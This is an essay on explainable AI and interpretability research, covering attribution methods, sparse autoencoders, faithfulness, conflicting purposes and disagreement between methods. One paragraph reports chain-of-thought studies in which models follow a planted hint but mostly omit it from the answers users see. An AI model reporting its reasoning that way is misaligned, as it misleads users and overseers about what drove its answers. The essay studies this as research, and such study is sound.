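# Why explanation research lacks agreed goals, and how shared evaluation metrics are meant to unite it

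## What is an explanation of an AI model?

Explanation research is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. It includes explainable AI, which mostly relates a model's outputs to its inputs, and interpretability research, much of which studies the computations in between. People need this research because modern neural networks get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the training examples, and a person reading the finished numbers cannot tell why a particular input led to a particular output.

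*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple example. A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into positive and negative, receives the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." It outputs "positive" with a confidence of 0.7. Researchers have built several families of methods to explain why the output is "positive", and they give different kinds of answers.

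### Explanations in terms of the input

Feature attribution gives each word a score for its importance to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, and for this review one would expect "like" and "great" to glow and "the" to stay pale. This is probably the most used family. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 24 had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. Four versions come up constantly:

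- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), deletes words at random many times over, records the model's output on each damaged copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds the words one at a time and averages the change that each word brings over all possible orders.
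- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way.
- Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute anyway, to set how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the text. Many researchers have read them as importance scores.

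An example from Hsia and colleagues can illustrate SHAP's averaging. In it, the confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed. Suppose those words are "like" and "great", and that the confidence is 0.5 with only "like" put back and 0.65 with only "great" put back (these two figures are invented). Then "like" adds 0.1 if it is put back first and 0.05 if second, an average of 0.075. "Great" adds 0.25 if first and 0.2 if second, an average of 0.225. The two scores sum to 0.3, the total drop in confidence. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up word scores, only this way of dividing the credit satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the scores sum to the total change.

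A rationale is cruder because it either includes a word or leaves it out. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted rationales to be short, coherent pieces of text that are enough to produce the same prediction as the full text. In their system, one network selects the fragments and a second network predicts from them. For the film review, a natural rationale would be the whole second sentence, "The acting is great."

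A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank customer with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This explains how the decision depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal logic. For the review, the counterfactual might be that "The acting is awful" would have turned the label negative. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, automated the search for such edits. Their method masks the words to which the classifier is most sensitive, has a language model fill the gaps given the opposite label, and looks for the smallest amount of masking that flips the label. On a sample of 5,000 longer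 film reviews, it flipped practically every label while changing about 17% of the words. Ross and colleagues point out that a heatmap doesn't show what would have had to be different for the model to give another label.

### Explanations in terms of the model's insides

Mechanistic interpretability describes how a model computes its output from its input. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) considers the hypothesis that this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons.

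A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo this. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and the total amount of activity in the list, so only a few entries are active for any given word. These entries are the features. An SAE explanation of the film review might be that a feature for praise and a feature for acting were active at the word "great". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool for exploring text classifiers in this way. Its example from a news classifier is a feature that activates on sports statistics.

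Features don't come with labels, though, so someone has to supply them. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature, then measured how well a language model could predict the feature's activity on other text from the description alone. A perfect score is 1. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and another description scored −0.11. Those are only two of the first five features in one layer of a small model, but they show that a label is a guess and may predict the feature's activity poorly.

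A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task, along with the routes by which information passes between them. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied a task very close to the review above in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave the language model GPT-2 small prompts with the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", and the model had to complete a verdict on the film. They found a circuit of nine attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Heads pick up sentiment at the adjective and the verb. Some of them write a summary of it at a later occurrence of the neutral word "movie", and others read from all three places and pass the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict.

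Language models can also supply explanations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A more familiar explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For example, a model might write that a reviewer likes the film and praises the acting, then classify the review as positive. Researchers test whether this reasoning can be trusted by planting a hint in the prompt, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checking whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, by a keyword count, 87.5% of the models' thinking text acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. Researchers disagree about how much this proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025)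 argues that reasoning can be faithful without ever mentioning the hint.

### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

Nearly all of these methods explain a finished model. The alternative is to build a model that a person can read. Lundberg and Lee, who work on explaining finished models, acknowledge that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For film reviews, such a model might be a table of points: two for "great", one for "like", and minus two for "boring", with a total above zero meaning the review is positive.

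Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions that deeply affect someone's life should use readable models. She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, and according to Rudin it is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal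 that black boxes should not be used for such decisions unless the deployer can prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists.

I find no such clean case for free text.

The points table fails even on "not great", and Moshkovitz and colleagues, Rudin among them, concede that large language models have no known readable-by-design form, so after-the-fact methods are often the only tools. Simple types of model can also be hard to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

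### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing two qualities that make an explanation good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person.

Suppose the film classifier learned from data in which satisfied viewers wrote short reviews, and it labels this review "positive" mainly because it is eight words long. A heatmap highlighting "like" and "great" would convince almost anyone, even though it would be false. Most readers would take the true explanation, that the review is short, for a malfunction.

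An explanation can reveal how a model works even when it seems implausible to people. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words it identified as important included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word is an absurd reason to classify a post as atheist, but the explanation exposed a real defect in the data that a more plausible one would have hidden. When Tigges and colleagues removed a model's internal representation of sentiment, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on one-sentence film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone, which a human reader would not highlight as evidence of sentiment.

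In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a negative film review in which the attention weights fell on "waste", as in "what a waste of time". When they constructed different weights that emphasised "was", the output hardly changed. "Waste" is the plausible reason, but the weights alone cannot establish that it was the model's reason. Other researchers have criticised this test, so it does not settle whether attention can ever explain anything. Explanations in fluent prose carry the same risk. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises work on models that translate internal activity into readable descriptions. These descriptions include verifiably false claims about the input, at a rate that does not fall with training.

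Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

### Checking an explanation

Checking the classifier itself is easy. People have read the review and agree that it is positive, so researchers can compare the model's label with a known correct answer, called the ground truth. A metric turns the model's quality into a number, such as the share of labels it gets right. Benchmarks fix the data, the models and the metrics so that researchers can compare different methods on equal terms.

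Explanations usually have no ground truth, since nobody has a list of the words that produced the 0.7. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets, including 2,000 film reviews, in which people marked the passages that support the correct label. Those marks are a ground truth for plausibility, since they record what persuades a human reader. *ERASER* has to test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the words an explanation highlights and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.

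The choice of metric can change the result even when the outputs are the same. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one scoring method rated 69.7% of language models' written reasoning as faithful, while another rated 82.6% of the same reasoning as faithful. Perhaps unsurprisingly, 15 of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

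Complete knowledge of the model would not always settle how much credit each input deserves, as a small example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Adapted to the film review, the example is a classifier whose score is the weaker of two signals, with "like" contributing a signal of 1 and "great" a signal of 3. The score is 1, and it would be 0 with both words absent. Integrated gradients raises both signals together from zero. The signal from "like" is always the weaker one, so only "like" affects the score, and it gets all the credit. SHAP is based on adding the words one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders. In either order, the first word added leaves the score at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each word gets half the credit.

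Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one "seems somewhat subjective". The first answer is more useful to someone who wants to raise the score, because a stronger "great" would change nothing. The second is more useful to someone who wants to know which words the score depends on, because removing either word brings it down to 0. So when two methods highlight different words, which one is better depends on what the explanation is for.

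## What are explanations for, and why has no single purpose won?

People want explanations of AI models for at least eight reasons. To see how they differ, imagine a bank whose model has refused a loan to a 62-year-old woman.

| Purpose | Who usually has it | What they would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Loan officers who work with the model | Can we rely on its scores? |
| Debugging | The model's developers | Did it pick up some accident of the training data? |
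| Audit | Regulators and courts | Who is responsible for the refusal, and do similar applicants get the same treatment? |
| Contesting a decision | The applicant | Was the refusal wrong or unfair? |
| Recourse | The applicant | What can I change to get the loan next time? |
| Scientific insight | Economists | What makes borrowers default? |
| Legal compliance | The bank's lawyers | Have we told her everything the law requires? |
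| AI safety | Researchers worried about advanced AI | Could the model do something dangerous that our tests have missed? |

The AI safety question suits a language model better than a loan model, but it belongs on the list because it has brought many researchers into the field.

Most of these purposes have advocates in the literature. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks which explanations would let affected people and regulators understand, discuss and contest a model's decisions. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats scientific goals as a separate reason for wanting interpretable models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim expected European Union rules to introduce a "right to explanation" by 2018.

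Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks one purpose does dominate. He writes that most research effort goes into helping people assess whether an automated decision is justified. The 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave other answers: 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to enhance trust, 18 to debug or improve a model, and three to comply with regulations. (The published list of goals has no entry for contesting a decision, so it may undercount Zerilli's purpose.)

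Trust is the vaguest item on the list, and Lipton considers several meanings. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good record of predictions should be enough and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might produce the feeling and do no other good. In a more demanding sense, trust means being willing to hand control to a model. People lose nothing by doing so if the model errs only on cases that they get wrong too, but to know that, they have to know which cases it gets wrong as well as how many.

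Another problem with trust as a goal is that bad explanations can produce it. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) warns that people can come to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. The paper cites a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were satisfied with empty information as long as it had the grammatical form of an explanation. If researchers scored explanations by how much trust they create, a false but persuasive explanation would score very well.

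### What the purposes have in common

Lipton found that the literature of the time gave "diverse and occasionally discordant" motives for explanation, but that they had something in common. The usual way to score a model needs only its predictions and the correct labels, so people who also ask for an explanation must care about something this score leaves out. For instance, a company that automates hiring wants productive staff, but it also wants to act ethically and legally, which is much harder to write into a training objective.

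His best example is a medical model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and gave those with asthma a lower risk than others. This matched the hospital's records, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had saved them. More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the rule fitted them, but a doctor who could read the rule would have objected at once.

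Lipton thinks the demand for explanations makes sense, but that the available methods don't meet it. European rules suggested that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. He reasons that a useful explanation must therefore make claims that people can show to be false, and give them a way to change the decision if they do. A heatmap over an applicant's data doesn't give the applicant a way to contest the decision, and Lipton found little published work on interpretability that dealt with contesting decisions. He concludes that researchers can fix a flawed method with a better one, but that neither algorithms nor experiments will help if they have formulated the problem badly.

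Doshi-Velez and Kim give a more general account of when people need explanations. They need them when the problem itself is incompletely specified, meaning that nobody can write down everything the system should do. This is different from ordinary uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain and reason from there. By contrast, nobody can list every situation in which a complicated system might fail, or put every notion of fairness into a formula. Their other cases are:

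- Science, where the goal is knowledge and nobody can fully specify in advance what would count as having gained it.
- Mismatched objectives, such as a clinical system that optimises cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- Trade-offs, such as privacy against accuracy, where each goal is clear but people may have to settle the balance case by case.

They see no need for an explanation when the specification is complete. Postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance run without one, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works.

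Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people ask for explanations where nobody has managed to write down the goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of explanation quality, because a measure needs a stated goal. They note that fairness and privacy researchers did state their goals in some areas, and rigorous work followed without needing interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim still want researchers to measure explanations by testing them on the task at hand, for example by checking whether people find more errors with them.

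Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those ends, but researchers stop looking for them when they treat interpretability as the problem rather than as one possible solution. She recommends restating the discussion in terms of the ends wherever possible.

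Her advice works well for the bank in some respects. To find out whether the model disadvantages older people, the bank can submit the same applications with different ages and compare the refusals, without needing any explanation. The pneumonia model is a harder case for her, because the hospital would first have had to suspect that asthma was a problem. Explanations seem most valuable for finding faults that nobody had thought to test for, but that goal is difficult to pursue directly. Krishnan herself does not abandon interpretability. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her as saying that the paper "does not make a decisive case" for doing so.

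### Where the purposes conflict

The long list of purposes causes trouble because one good explanation often can't serve them all. Freiesleben and König (2023) show this in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (XAI is short for explainable AI). They use counterfactual explanations as their example because Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell originally offered these for understanding, contesting and recourse at once.

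Suppose the woman of 62 earns £30,000, and the model would have granted her the loan if she had earned £45,000 or if she had been 50. A program that searches for recourse, a way for her to get the next loan, should tell her about income and leave out age, since she can't become younger. But if she wants to contest the refusal, that program would omit the fact she most needs, because the effect of her age may be evidence of discrimination. Freiesleben and König suspect that counterfactuals are the wrong tool for understanding the model, because each one reveals so little about it.

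Putting age back in may still not be enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) describes recourse and contesting as counterparts. People who seek recourse accept that the decision was correct and try to meet its conditions, whereas people who contest it think it may be wrong, perhaps because the bank holds false information about them and correcting it would change the outcome. The paper finds that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, are of limited value for contesting. If a counterfactual mentions only income, the applicant has no reason to check whether the bank has recorded her debts correctly.

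Recourse can also work against the lender. Lipton notes that borrowers can lower their ratio of debt to available credit by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their credit rating without making them more able to repay. An explanation that recommended this would be faithful to the model and useful to the borrower, but the model's predictions would get worse as more people followed it.

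Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its sensor inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the decision so that it can work out who should pay for the wall. Gilpin and colleagues say that an explanation made for one of these roles is useless for the others. That is probably too strong, since a court might well want the developer's account as evidence, but no single account would satisfy all three.

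### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating explanation with justification. Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. The two can coincide. In the film review from the previous section, "The acting is great" is a good reason to call the review positive. But if the classifier actually based its label on the review's length, that sentence justifies the label without explaining it.

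An explanation can also fail to justify an answer. Krishnan compares explaining a neural network causally to a person explaining their answer by describing how their neurons are firing. The description might be completely true without showing whether the answer was any good.

The distinction resembles the one between faithfulness and plausibility, but it isn't quite the same, because people can find good reasons unconvincing.

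Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that a refused applicant should get the justification. They think fair procedure, trustworthiness, and the ability to contest decisions and plan around them depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why its decision is correct. Their view has some merit, because if the bank can show that the applicant could not have repaid the loan, an account of the network's internal activity is unlikely to help her.

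Good reasons for a decision are easy to find afterwards. Lipton points to college admissions, where officials' appeals to leadership or originality often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Leadership may be an excellent reason to admit someone even when it wasn't the reason for the decision. In the same way, a bank could cite low income to justify refusing an applicant when its model had in fact responded to age. To find out whether the bank treated her fairly, the applicant needs both the actual reasons and a standard for judging them, and a justification supplies only the standard.

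Freiesleben and König want explainable AI to give the actual reasons for a model's predictions. They object to "explainers" whose only access to the model is a single prediction, because such systems can only produce justifications. They acknowledge that people often rationalise their own decisions, but see no reason to accept this from machines.

### Why researchers have not agreed

There are several possible causes of the disagreement, and they don't all explain it equally well.

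According to Freiesleben and König, when researchers have no correct answer to check explanations against, they define a formal property, design a method to optimise it, and then compare other methods by that property, even if those methods had a different aim. The benchmark then serves to promote the researchers' own method.

But choosing a purpose often brings back a kind of ground truth, so the lack of ground truth can't be the root of the disagreement over purpose. If an explanation is meant to help developers debug, researchers can check whether the developers find the bugs. If it is meant to estimate some property of the process that produced the data, they can simulate a process with known properties and see how close the estimate comes. This is why Freiesleben and König want researchers to choose a purpose before they build a benchmark. The lack of ground truth does explain why the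 disagreement lasts, because researchers can keep their preferred methods when none is clearly shown to be worse.

**"Explanation" means several things.** Gilpin and colleagues call it a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs in many meanings. Freiesleben and König distinguish some of these meanings by what a method explains and what it uses to explain it. A method may explain the model's prediction, the real-world quantity that the model predicts, or some element inside the model. It may use the model's inputs, the real-world factors behind those inputs, the training data, or other elements inside the model. That gives twelve combinations, and in each the link may be causal or only an association.

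For the loan, "low income" could explain why the model refused or why people default, which are different claims. Rudin likewise notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Research on the insides of models has a similar problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that questions such as "What does this head do?" leave implicit what the researcher is trying to find out. Someone who asks this about an attention head might want to know which texts activate it, or what the model could no longer do without it.

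Researchers also disagree about the terms related to "explanation". *GFGE* (2026) finds three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some researchers think an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default. Others think that explainable models are interpretable, but that interpretable models are not always explainable. A third group uses the words interchangeably. The meaning of "justification" also varies. Freiesleben and König use it to mean good reasons for a decision, while *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) connects it with the use of the model as such and distinguishes it from both recourse and contesting.

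This kind of ambiguity should be easy to fix, since researchers can say which meaning they intend. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that the right description depends on one's purpose, and asks researchers to state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with how much uncertainty. It notes that existing methods already make these choices implicitly. But Lipton asked for similar clarity in 2016, and the confusion remains a decade later. Ambiguous words are therefore probably more a symptom of the lack of a shared purpose than its cause, since people have had little reason to be precise.

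**Audiences differ.** This is the most solid cause, and more research won't remove it. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours or days. Someone looking for bias needs to know the model's general patterns, and a rejected applicant needs the reasons for one decision. In Gilpin and colleagues' medical example, a radiologist wants to know about visual features of an X-ray, other physicians want to know how to interpret it, and a developer wants the network's weights and activity.

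Gilpin and colleagues propose highly faithful explanations for developers and regulators, moderately faithful ones for a system's users, and less faithful ones for the people its decisions affect, whose confidence the explanation is meant to gain. This last proposal is hard to reconcile with their own warning about unwarranted trust. A patient, for example, seems to need a true explanation at least as much as a developer does, even if it has to be shorter.

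The field can reasonably have several purposes because explanations serve different audiences, but each paper still needs a purpose. Even proponents of usefulness as the shared criterion ask researchers to identify their audience, as the checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) does.

**Two communities developed separately.** Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace this history through the changing use of the word "mechanistic". By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing studies of what neural networks represent internally, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. He wanted to distinguish his analysis of circuits from the heatmaps that made up most interpretability work in that field, which many researchers were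 losing faith in.

Olah's approach was new for images. In 2021 the research programme moved to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Many of the newcomers had trained outside NLP, or outside machine learning entirely. Often they came because they believed that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and when they found out, some complained that it was reinventing their tools.

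As a result, "mechanistic" now has four meanings. It can refer to:

1. research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
2. any research on a network's insides;
3. any research by the community that formed around the term;
4. all research on interpreting AI, and language models in particular.

The third meaning depends on who wrote a paper rather than what they did, which leads to some odd classifications. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. He classed ROME as not mechanistic, even though it uses activation patching to edit what a model has learned.

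The split explains the duplicated work and much of the confusing vocabulary, but it explains the field's lack of an agreed purpose less convincingly. Lipton complained about discordant motives four years before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe also think that both communities share a sense of social responsibility, intellectual curiosity and a wish to improve their tools, while people concerned about catastrophic risk disagree among themselves about how much mechanistic work helps. By 2024 the communities were already drawing closer. They shared speakers at meetings, and many NLP researchers had adopted the label, partly because it attracted students and grant money. If separation had been the main problem, we would expect complaints about purpose to have faded since then, but they haven't.

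### Methods before objectives

The remaining reason is that researchers built methods first and asked what they were for afterwards, if at all. Freiesleben and König caricature the typical paper, in which researchers say that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust, transparency or finding bugs. The researchers then present some theorems, an implementation and attractive pictures that look just as the reader would expect. Finally, they report that their new method beats all the others on a benchmark they made up. Freiesleben and König deliberately name no examples, so their paper doesn't show how common this is.

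Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed what explainability papers claim to do. They took papers from two recent years each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, and searched the abstracts for "explainability", "interpretability" and the matching adjectives. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models. They also used it to answer 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed to do, but not to judge the quality of the work.

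| What the paper claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Shows a concrete use, such as debugging | 76% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Proposes a new metric | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of its objective | 11% |
| Includes a study with human users | 11% |

The figures varied little by conference, with new methods in 75% to 80% of papers and formal definitions in 7% to 16%. In a smaller check on two 2025 conferences, the model found formal definitions in none of the papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and in about 4% of those from ACL, the main NLP conference.

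To check how reliably a language model had read 617 papers, the researchers picked 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also averages roughly one pair per question, so it gives almost no information about the model's accuracy on the question about definitions.

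The exact figure of 11% deserves little weight, because the model's errors could put it well off the true share. If the model was wrong 12% of the time both for papers with a formal definition and for papers without one, it would have labeled 12% of the papers as having one even if none did. If all its errors were missed definitions, the true share would be about 23%. Either way, most papers don't define their objective formally.

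The survey question also covered only formal *mathematical* definitions, but a paper can have a clear purpose in plain words. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this, saying that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical if it specifies what the paper explains and to whom. Most papers do mention a purpose, with 76% claiming some concrete use, but few turn it into something another researcher could test. Calling the field "purpose-free" is therefore too harsh. Machine learning conferences also reward new methods on every topic, and the survey has no comparison group, so the 77% doesn't show that explanation research is unusual.

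Freiesleben and König don't accept that simply wanting to know how models work justifies explanation research. They argue that as long as the field has no agreed definition of an explanation, only a practical purpose connects these techniques to the real world. Moshkovitz and colleagues are more lenient. They mainly criticise methods that promise to be useful to someone, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is to understand deep learning scientifically.

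A more serious objection is that young fields often get their methods before their theory. In deep learning, people found architectures and training algorithms that worked, and theorists are still trying to explain why. Perhaps explanation research also needs a period of trial and error, and agreement on its foundations will grow out of the methods that survive. A related worry is that many current methods are so flawed that building theory around them would waste effort.

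Moshkovitz and colleagues answer the worry about flawed methods by saying that foundations means clear goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not theorems about existing techniques. They answer the comparison with deep learning by arguing that its progress was visible. Predictions became measurably more accurate, and researchers converged on the same benchmarks, so everybody could see which methods worked best. Explanation research has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

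The reply is convincing about the difference between the two fields, but it also changes the diagnosis of what explanation research lacks. Deep learning didn't have an established theory either, but it had labelled data, which let people who otherwise disagreed agree on whether a model had improved. If that made the difference, explanation research may need an accepted way to measure progress more urgently than a definition of "explanation".

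## What has the disagreement cost?

Without an accepted measure of progress, people have had no good way to choose between contradictory explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanations conflict and what people do about it. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used feature attribution in their work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

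### Methods that contradict each other

Measuring disagreement takes some care because the scores come in different units. SHAP's scores add up to a change in the model's output, while LIME's are coefficients in a fitted sum, and 24 of the 25 interviewees thought the raw numbers were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, four of which compare the top few features in two explanations:

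- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

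Suppose one method explains the refused loan by income, age and debts, in that order, and another by income, debts and savings. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only income has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.33. If income counts against the applicant in both explanations but debts have opposite signs, sign agreement is also 0.33.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. Where a method relies on random sampling, they took enough samples for its results to stabilize, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement. On a classifier of news articles, they compared the top 11 words, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On a model of COMPAS risk scores, the two methods in 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly reversed order from each other for multiple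 defendants. Feature agreement was higher on that model, but it was bound to be fairly high, because two lists of five features drawn from only seven must share at least three.

The strongest and weakest correlations between methods were both on images. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's sensitivity over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

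Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For example, a model's score might be 2*a* + 0.5*b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 4. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, so it gives 2 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. Gradient-times-input multiplies these by the input values and gets 0.2 and 2, which reverses the order. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, gives the same result. Both orderings are correct, since a small change in *a* would affect the score more, but *b* contributed most of it. The COMPAS results fit this pattern, with gradient-times-input and integrated gradients agreeing strongly with each other and disagreeing strongly with the plain gradient.

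People choosing between explanations rarely seem to reason this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, about half of them academics, five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose a version of SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient-times-input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Judging by intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, and could lead people to reject a faithful explanation of a badly behaved model.

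Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement, and five had no way to resolve the disagreement. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, but that is 12 of only 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model, making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective so that developers can decide how much disagreement to tolerate. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

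### A case where the right answer was known

Genomics allows a better test because biologists know some of the answers. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) studies models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps control genes, will bind to a stretch of DNA. For over 88,000 sequences, a public database gives the position of the motif, the short pattern to which the protein binds. The paper applies five explanation methods to three models and five proteins.

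The best-matched pair of methods had an average rank correlation of 0.373, and the worst had −0.021. These figures cover every position in the sequence, including many that probably don't matter, so the order of irrelevant positions may lower them. The researchers also compared the 20 positions that each method scored highest, and the best pair had an overlap of 0.494. This measure divides the shared positions by all positions on either list, so 0.494 means that the two lists share about 13 of their 20 entries, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. That is decent agreement, but the other nine pairs agreed less.

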